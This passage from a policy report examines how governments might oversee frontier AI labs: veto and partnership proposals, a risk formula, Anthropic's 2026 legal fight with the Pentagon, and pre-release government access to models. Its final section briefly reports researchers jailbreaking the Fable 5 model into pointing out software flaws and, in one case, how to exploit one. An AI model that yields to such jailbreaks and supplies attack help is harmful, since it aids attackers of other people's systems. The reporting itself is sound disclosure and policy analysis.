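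Bostrom observes that defense contractors have protected themselves from government takeover by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important districts. AGI firms might try the same, he writes, but they would employ fewer people for their size and would need other allies. He therefore wants political and business elites to buy shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose confiscation. They would have the same reason to oppose a safety rule that cut the company's profits. Critics of the military-industrial complex would call this shareholding capture, because it strengthens the company's veto and weakens the government's.

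Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to fall behind if AI advances very fast, and oversight may then require "an unusually close coupling" between the company and the government. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials working inside the company, or a formal partnership. Officials inside the company would learn more about it than any outside regulator, but they would also come to share its deadlines and its view of its rivals.

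On LessWrong, one reader objected that the plan would give founders and early investors a vast fortune for work he considered harmful. He said he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because of the danger from AI. Bostrom answered that they had invested under the existing rules and that society should presume against confiscating their gains afterwards, though governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily. When someone warned that corporate insiders might divert the company's wealth to themselves, Bostrom replied that public officials and heads of charities also misuse their positions, so critics needed a reason to think companies were worse. He doubted that academic research on corruption would settle this, and thought the answer might depend on how far one trusts the particular people likely to run the company or the government's project.

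### An allied partnership, and a project with no company

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes that the United States build frontier AI jointly with its democratic allies and with companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies and allied governments could complain or leave but would have no formal vote, whereas the company in Bostrom's proposal could say no. Belfield compares the partnership to the program that produced the F-35 fighter, in which Lockheed Martin led the work and allied countries helped pay for it in return for limited access. He admits that the program became notorious for delays and overruns.

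Belfield rejected a fully state-run project partly because buying the companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars, while taking them without payment would face strong legal and political opposition. He also argued that a government gets better work from willing partners. He ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project came first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. He ranked the national project as the most secure against theft but the most open to misuse.

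Belfield considered letting the partners decide by consensus or by majority vote, but expected the US government to reject both, since consensus could lead to deadlock and a majority could outvote it. The US government would therefore make the decisions after informing or consulting the others. It would still need to keep most of them reasonably content, because they could withdraw and take their money and expertise with them. The allies have some bargaining power because a Dutch company, ASML, makes equipment that chipmakers need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips. Belfield also thought that a president would struggle to plan a surprise attack in secret if foreign governments and companies had to take part.

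A lab's threat to leave would be strongest during the pilot project, when the models were least dangerous, and would lose much of its force as the project succeeded. In a later phase of the plan, the partnership absorbs the remaining private and national projects, and chipmakers sell their best chips to it first, or eventually only to it. A lab that left then would have nowhere to train a frontier model.

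Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a case where the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should. Because no company could refuse anything in such a project, she tries to build the ability to refuse into the project.

The most important of her seven safety features is a board of technical experts. Congress would give it legal authority to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model or giving an AI system wider permissions. Developers would have to show that continuing was safe before moving to the next stage. Technical staff as well as senior leaders could start an emergency pause. Employees could challenge a safety decision through a formal process that had to resolve their complaint, and a representative could speak for them to keep them anonymous. A separate office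 would prepare for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

She also wants a way to report bad news quickly, modeled on CRITIC, a Cold War system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities.

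The board resembles the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories, who write yearly assessments that their superiors are forbidden by law to edit. The board would have more power, because it could stop the work as well as criticize it. How much it would restrain a president depends on who chose its members and who could dismiss them. Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that the Defense Production Act might let the government take so much of the country's computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute this. If the government did so, researchers who resigned in protest would have no rival American lab to join.

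| Proposal | Who builds the models | Who decides on training and release | Who could stop an abuse by officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Project | Merged labs, probably in a joint venture | The government's chain of command | Congress, courts, and people who refuse orders |
| Soft nationalization | Private labs | The labs at first, then increasingly officials | Courts, and a lab that still has room to refuse |
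| Open global investment | One or more companies | The company, unless the government forbids it | The company, if no rival takes its place |
| Allied partnership | Companies and governments together | The US government, after consultation | Partners who threaten to leave |
| Centralized government project | Government teams | Project leaders, with the board's approval | The board, and staff who trigger a pause |

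### What a veto is worth

Compared with a single veto, Bostrom's dual veto adds a second party that can refuse to go along with an abuse, but the company could also attempt an abuse itself. A simple formula shows when the added protection outweighs the added risk. The formula and its numbers are this report's own illustration and do not come from any of these proposals.

Let p be the chance that officials attempt a serious abuse over some period, such as using AI to spy on political opponents. The company refuses to help with probability r, and its refusal actually stops the abuse with probability e. Let q be the chance that the company's leaders attempt an abuse of their own, which the state blocks with probability b. Finally, c is the chance of an abuse that both sides want. The risk from the partnership is then roughly

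p × (1 − r × e) + q × (1 − b) + c.

In a state-run project with no company able to refuse, the risk is simply p.

Suppose that officials and company leaders are equally dangerous, with p and q both at 5 percent. The company refuses 60 percent of the time and its refusal works 70 percent of the time, so it stops 42 percent of the officials' attempts. That cuts the risk from officials to 2.9 percent. The state blocks 70 percent of the company's attempts, which cuts the risk from company leaders to 1.5 percent. Joint abuses add 0.5 percentage points. The total is 4.9 percent, barely below the 5 percent for the state-run project.

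| Case | r | e | b | Risk from officials | Risk from the company | Joint abuse (c) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-run project | – | – | – | 5.0% | – | – | 5.0% |
| Partnership with a strong veto | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Partnership with willing rivals | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.1% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Captured partners | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 10.2% |

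If rival companies are willing to help the state, the partnership is more dangerous than the state-run project. The company refuses as often as before, but officials can usually get the same help elsewhere, so e falls to 0.3 and the total risk rises to 6.1 percent. Such substitution kept Project Maven going after Google left. If the partners have also captured each other, the company seldom refuses, the state seldom investigates, and they have more to gain from acting together. The total risk is then 10.2 percent, about twice that of the state-run project.

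The partnership is safer only if

p × r × e is greater than q × (1 − b) + c.

The left side is the risk that the company removes by refusing officials, and the right side is the risk that the company's presence adds. In the strong-veto case these are 2.1 percent and 2.0 percent, so a small change in any number can reverse the result. For example, if joint abuses rose from 0.5 to 0.7 percent, the state-run project would be safer. With the other numbers unchanged, a refusal has to stop the act at least two times in three for the partnership to be safer.

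A company's veto is more useful when the government is more dangerous. If p were 10 percent, the partnership would reduce the risk from 10 percent to 7.8 percent. If p were 1 percent, it would raise the risk from 1 percent to about 2.6 percent, because the company would have few government abuses to stop and would add its own risk of abuse. People who accept the same formula can therefore choose different arrangements, depending on whether they trust or fear their government.

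The formula also shows why it is hard to say how many labs would be best, a question on which Bostrom takes no side. Each of several labs would depend less on official favor than a single company would, so it would be freer to refuse, but its refusal would achieve less because the others could step in. Suppose a merger raised e from 0.3 to 0.7 but cut r from 0.6 to 0.25. The company would have stopped 18 percent of the officials' attempts before the merger and 17.5 percent after it. Several labs that kept an agreement to refuse the same things would stop more attempts than in either case, but competitors have strong reasons to break such an agreement, and antitrust law may forbid it.

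Adding the risks together slightly overstates the total, because more than one abuse could occur. If the abuses are independent, the strong-veto case comes to 4.8 percent instead of 4.9. A bigger problem is that the formula counts every abuse as equally bad, though a coup is far worse than an illegal search and much harder to reverse. The term c should include only abuses that would not happen without the company, such as a deal in which officials protect its monopoly in return for help with surveillance. Abuses that officials would have tried on their own belong in p.

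The comparison is unfair to the state-run project because it leaves out people inside the government who refuse orders. Justice Department officials who threatened to resign in 2004 changed the NSA's wiretapping program more than Qwest's refusal did. If such people, or a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse describes, stopped 30 percent of officials' attempts at abuse, the risk from the state-run project would fall to 3.5 percent. The partnership's total risk would fall only to about 4.0 percent, because they would not prevent the 2 percent that comes from the company's own abuses and the joint ones. But a state-run project's own managers might plant a secret loyalty in a model, and the formula counts that risk as zero.

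More capable AI could change nearly all of these numbers at once. It makes abuse more tempting and easier, which raises p and q. If both doubled to 10 percent and the strong veto held, the partnership would still be slightly safer than the state-run project, at 9.3 percent against 10, but almost twice as dangerous as before. The veto might not hold if AI replaced the employees who would object. Google left Project Maven after its employees protested, but a lab that had replaced most of its researchers with AI would have far fewer people to protest, as would a government department that had done the same.

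## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms, 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth excluded the company as a security risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, which issued opposite rulings. The lawsuits also made public emails and memos that officials and contractors usually keep private, so this refusal is much easier to study than Qwest's or Yahoo's.

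### The agreement and its two restrictions

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements of the same size that summer.

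Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But it always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction. Once it had delivered the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, it could not see what users typed, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores. If an analyst had used Claude to track thousands of Americans, the company would probably have learned of it from a leak or a news report.

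Anthropic also limits Claude by training it to decline some requests, such as help making biological weapons. In 2025 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran into these limits because they were using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. The appeals court later relied heavily on such refusals, although they have little to do with the contract's two restrictions.

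For two years the Pentagon did not treat the restrictions as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its records contain no mention of a supply chain risk from the company before March 2, 2026.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal site for AI tools. Officials told Anthropic it must drop every restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

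Amodei gave a different reason for each restriction. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without human control, a technical objection that better models might remove. He objected to surveillance mainly because he thought the law had not anticipated what AI could do. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On January 9, while the talks continued, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. The order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". That month, Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI against their own people, and anonymous sources argued each side's case to the press.

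Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, cutting it off from the Pentagon and other agencies, or declare it essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

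Judge Lin later treated the contradiction between these two threats as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. But the threats worked well together as bargaining tactics, because they left Anthropic no comfortable way to refuse.

On February 26 Amodei answered publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

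### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

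Agencies obeyed within hours or days. The Treasury, the State Department and several others stopped using Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, afterwards wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the letter designating it a risk to national security that day. Later that week, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

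### Two supply chain laws

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Congress wrote both to keep spies and saboteurs out of government computers, but the two laws define "supply chain risk" differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by Congress | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
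| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Main safeguard | A written finding that milder measures would not work, explained to Congress | The same finding, plus notice to the supplier beforehand unless the matter is urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
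| Result for Anthropic | Designation unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Exclusion lawful, September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |

The wording of the newer law makes the government's case easier. Officials do not have to show that a supplier is an adversary, and "manipulate" covers more conduct than "subvert".

### The California ruling

In March, Judge Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252. In August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims without a trial, because neither side disputed the key facts.

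She found first that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the ban, and the government then had to show that it would have imposed the ban anyway. Much of the evidence came from the officials. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had denounced the company's arrogance and ideology the day after Amodei's public refusal.

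The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, and would have acted even if the company had refused quietly. Judge Lin did not believe this, since Anthropic had kept similar restrictions for two years while officials praised its work. The government's lawyers had also written that the Pentagon worried about secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the ban just by signing.

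She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by punishing it before it could respond. A response might have corrected a basic error in the memo. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company explained under oath why this was impossible, and the government stopped defending the claim. The government argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, though the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

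Judge Lin ruled that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert sabotage, not at open arguments over contract terms. Hegseth had not explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but the assessment came from the official negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with the company.

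Michael's friendly email of March 4 can support either side's account of the government's motive. The government said that officials punishing a company for its opinions would not have kept negotiating with it. Judge Lin thought officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and then quietly make a deal. It is hard to see why an official who believed that Anthropic might sabotage American forces would have been so eager to sign.

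### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under section 4713, and in April it declined to suspend that exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war.

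In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view of the risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and those refusals had more than once blocked government users' requests. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Defense News, quotes Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

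The majority also rejected the constitutional claims that had succeeded in California. It held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It found no breach of due process because the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and given it a fair chance to contest the decision.

Some of this evidence looks weaker beside the California record. The CDC's trouble involved the commercial model. The dispute about an operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in it. News reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

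The majority's broader point, that nobody can fully predict what a large model will do, is harder to dismiss. At the hearing in May, Judge Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A commander has reason to worry about a model whose maker deliberately trained it to refuse some requests. But OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude's technology is no riskier than other black-box AI. If unpredictability is enough to justify excluding a lab, a defense secretary could exclude any lab he chose.

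Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision and said she saw no evidence that Anthropic had acted maliciously. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's own words described a narrower threat. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what might now count as a supply chain risk.

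On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted at that time that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

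The two rulings can be in effect at the same time. The Pentagon may bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Other agencies may use Claude, and defense contractors may use it in the rest of their business. The courts agree that the Pentagon never had to buy from Anthropic. They disagree about why it stopped doing so, and about how much evidence it needed before calling the company a danger.

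### The case for the government

Amodei was not elected, unlike the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which writes the laws of war. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. It argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It added that a supplier who can withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk for the military, even without intending sabotage.

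Anthropic strengthened this argument during the talks. According to Michael, the company said at a December 4 meeting that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its restrictions. Judge Lin describes this as an offer of flexibility. It was, but a commander in the middle of an attack would have had to telephone a private company for permission, whereas officers can at least plan around a flat prohibition.

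Restrictions are also hard to interpret. "Mass surveillance" has no agreed legal meaning, and an analyst looking for a foreign spy among thousands of American phone records might not know whether the term applied. At a July hearing that Parloff, a legal reporter, covered live for Lawfare, the government's lawyers also worried that a company might build its private moral views into a model without telling anyone. If one lab may forbid surveillance of Americans, another may forbid defending an ally or helping with deportations, so people who like Anthropic's restrictions might not like the next company's.

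This is a good argument for not depending on Anthropic, but a much weaker one for forbidding other companies to deal with it or stopping civilian agencies from using Claude for office work. The Pentagon could have let the contract end, as Google did with Project Maven, or asked for a transition to another supplier. "Veto" is also too strong a word for what one lab can do while several others sell similar models. It would be accurate if only one company had a suitable model, or if all the labs insisted on the same restriction.

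### The trouble with "lawful"

Anthropic responded that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. In an email to Michael, Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law did not address. Agencies already buy Americans' personal data from brokers. Until recently this posed little threat to most people, because someone had to read the data and connect it. A capable model could combine purchased records on millions of people into a profile of each one. Every step might be lawful, even though Congress has never voted to allow such profiling.

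The executive branch also decides for itself, at least at first, what the law permits. After 2001, officials assured phone companies that the NSA's wiretapping was legal, and they could have relied on an "all lawful uses" clause just as confidently. The limits on autonomous weapons come largely from a Pentagon directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite.

The Pentagon said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. By that account, the two sides were fighting over a principle, and the restrictions would not have blocked anything the military wanted to do, so officials who believed this could have accepted them with little difficulty. Similarly, Anthropic was risking a great deal for promises it could not enforce, since it could not check how anyone used the model.

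If the law is out of date, Congress is the proper body to change it. A company's usage policy binds only its own customers, and the company can drop it at any time, as Google did in 2025 with its commitments on weapons and surveillance. Anthropic's restrictions were a stopgap at best, though Congress had passed nothing to replace them.

### What the other labs signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the evening of February 27, hours after Hegseth's announcement, and then published some of the contract language. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. For intelligence work, the contract lists the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other existing rules.

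Most of these terms repeat limits that already bound the Pentagon. OpenAI said that the contract fixed the rules as they stood at signing, so a later, looser policy would not apply. It also pointed to technical protections, saying its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and cleared OpenAI employees involved. These protections could give OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov, if OpenAI were willing to use it. In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the protections "safety theater".

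Many of OpenAI's users and employees disliked the deal. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the announcement had looked opportunistic and sloppy. OpenAI and the Pentagon added a term that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The term also covers tracking people through commercially purchased data, the gap Amodei had worried about. OpenAI said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its services without a further contract change.

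The new language is much more restrictive than "all lawful uses", but its protection depends heavily on the word "intentionally". As with PRISM, an agency could aim a program at foreigners and say that it had collected Americans' messages unintentionally.

Altman told employees in early March that decisions about military operations belonged to the government. According to a CNBC transcript that Techdirt quotes, he said they might think one strike was good and another invasion bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." A few days earlier, answering questions on X, he had written that he had long thought building AGI might be better as a government project, but that this seemed unlikely on the current course. He wanted a close partnership between governments and the companies instead. He also said he would be terrified of a world in which AI companies acted as if they had more power than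 the government, and of a government that decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable.

His position is coherent if the government obeys good laws. If officials interpret the law badly, it leaves a company little to do except enforce whatever the contract says. OpenAI did ask the Pentagon not to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

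In April The Information reported that Google, like xAI before it, had signed a classified agreement covering any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly stated that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with several companies, but not Anthropic, to put their AI on its classified networks. The companies included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which had bought xAI.

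### What the refusal cost and what it stopped

Anthropic was free to refuse, but refusing cost it far more than one contract. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about continuing to work with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and half or more of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients. Judge Lin's injunction prevented much of this, so the courts did protect the right to refuse, but that protection has so far failed for work with the Pentagon.

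The weeks before the injunction may influence other companies more than the ruling that followed. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without warning or evidence. A smaller lab might not have survived long enough to win, so the board of such a lab may accept the government's terms at the start.

Anthropic could afford to fight the Pentagon because most of its income came from other customers. Its Pentagon agreement, worth at most $200 million over two years, mattered much less to it than Pentagon orders do to Lockheed Martin. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings threatened this independence because it would have made Anthropic's private customers choose between the company and the military. If the courts had allowed the ban, having many customers would have protected a lab only when few of them sold to the Pentagon.

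Outsiders learned far more from this dispute than from years of quiet cooperation. The government had to file its memo and the negotiators' emails on a public docket, and under questioning it abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access a running system. Former military leaders, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians submitted briefs to the appeals court. The public still cannot see how the Pentagon uses any lab's models and has read only the parts of the new contracts that companies published or reporters obtained.

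Anthropic's refusal lost most of its direct effect because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. It had a replacement for classified work the same evening and several within about two months. If it wanted a model for the uses Anthropic had forbidden, it could look among suppliers that had promised less. Nobody outside the government knows whether it has tried. In terms of the earlier break-even condition, the refusal had a low chance of stopping an abuse, as when a partner company has willing rivals.

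The refusal still had some effect. The public argument that Anthropic started led to OpenAI's amended surveillance clause, so one of the substitutes came with a restriction close to the one Hegseth had rejected. The Pentagon accepted such a term from another supplier, which makes it harder to believe that the term itself was intolerable.

Replacing Claude also took time. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used it in strikes on Iran that began the day after the ban. After the March injunction, the administration removed its labels and let employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing the model, but the government's lawyers told Judge Lin that Anthropic's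 federal contracts had not been terminated. The removal therefore seems to have been slower and less complete than the original order required.

In April 2026, while the appeals court was leaving the exclusion in place, news outlets reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model. Several labs could replace Claude for ordinary work, but officials evidently thought Mythos was worth having even from a company they had called a threat. A lab's refusal is harder to get around when its model is clearly ahead, but a competitor may catch up within a few months.

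## Government access to AI models before release, 2023 to 2026

At the start of 2023, government officials generally saw a new AI model when everyone else did. In April 2026, the NSA reportedly had Anthropic's Mythos model while the public could not buy it, because Anthropic was choosing who received it and consulting officials.

### From a reporting duty to testing agreements

President Biden created the first formal channel for the government to get information about unreleased models in October 2023, with an executive order that drew on the Defense Production Act. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company training one had to tell the government about the work, its protections against theft and the results of its safety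 tests. It did not have to hand over the model, so officials could not check the test results. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

Voluntary testing of AI models by the US government continued from the Biden administration into the Trump administration. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, assess their models, as Decrypt's *OpenAI and Anthropic Open Up to US AI Safety Institute* reported. The Trump administration renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release, according to EY, a consulting firm.

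These agreements give officials much better information than the 2023 reports did, since government testers can try the model themselves. But a lab can stop cooperating, and the public learns that a test took place but may not learn the result.

### Mythos and the list of partners

Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic therefore gave it first to 12 American technology and financial firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, so they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar. It called the program Project Glasswing.

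According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Anthropic added some 40 American software companies to the list in consultation with US security agencies, then gave the government the names of 111 more organizations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. One of these, according to The Washington Post, was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. News accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

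Some restriction made sense because a general release would have helped attackers as well as defenders. But access was very valuable. A bank with Mythos could fix its systems months before a competitor without it. Anthropic and the administration were deciding in private who got that advantage, with no public procedure for applying or appealing.

The NSA's own use of the model became public through leaks. In April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two sources, though Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). In June, the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. According to Paganini's *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (2026), people familiar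 with the arrangement thought the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran, but it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up the software.

The Pentagon was excluding Anthropic as a supply chain risk at the time. The company's conduct was easier to explain than the government's, because it had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, but not hacking of foreign networks. Still, it was lending staff to an agency that was about to gain a large say over its future releases, on terms that neither side has published.

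### The terms of the June 2026 order

President Trump planned to sign an order in May on early government access to AI models but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after prominent technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The version he signed on June 2 allows 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

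*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, applies to "covered frontier models", which officials identify with a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A model that was very good at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

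Under the framework, a developer may ask whether its model is covered, let the government examine it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get it early. The 30-day period is a maximum and ends when the developer gives the model to those partners, though the public may wait much longer.

The government's access is subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Most of these would protect the developer, for example from an official who copies its model or takes its secrets to a rival. A rule on use could also stop the NSA from using a model it received for testing in operations against foreign networks. The order leaves the content of these rules to the framework, which officials finished in August but did not publish.

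The order also says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops officials from using that section to build a licensing system, but another clause preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. The section does not require anyone to publish the test, the threshold or the names of covered models, or to report the results to Congress.

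### The restriction on Fable 5

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners and put Fable 5, which had much stronger ones, on general sale. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to point out flaws in some software and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one.

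Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a White House call about something else, and officials urged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. The Decoder reported that five other companies had also helped prompt the government's response.

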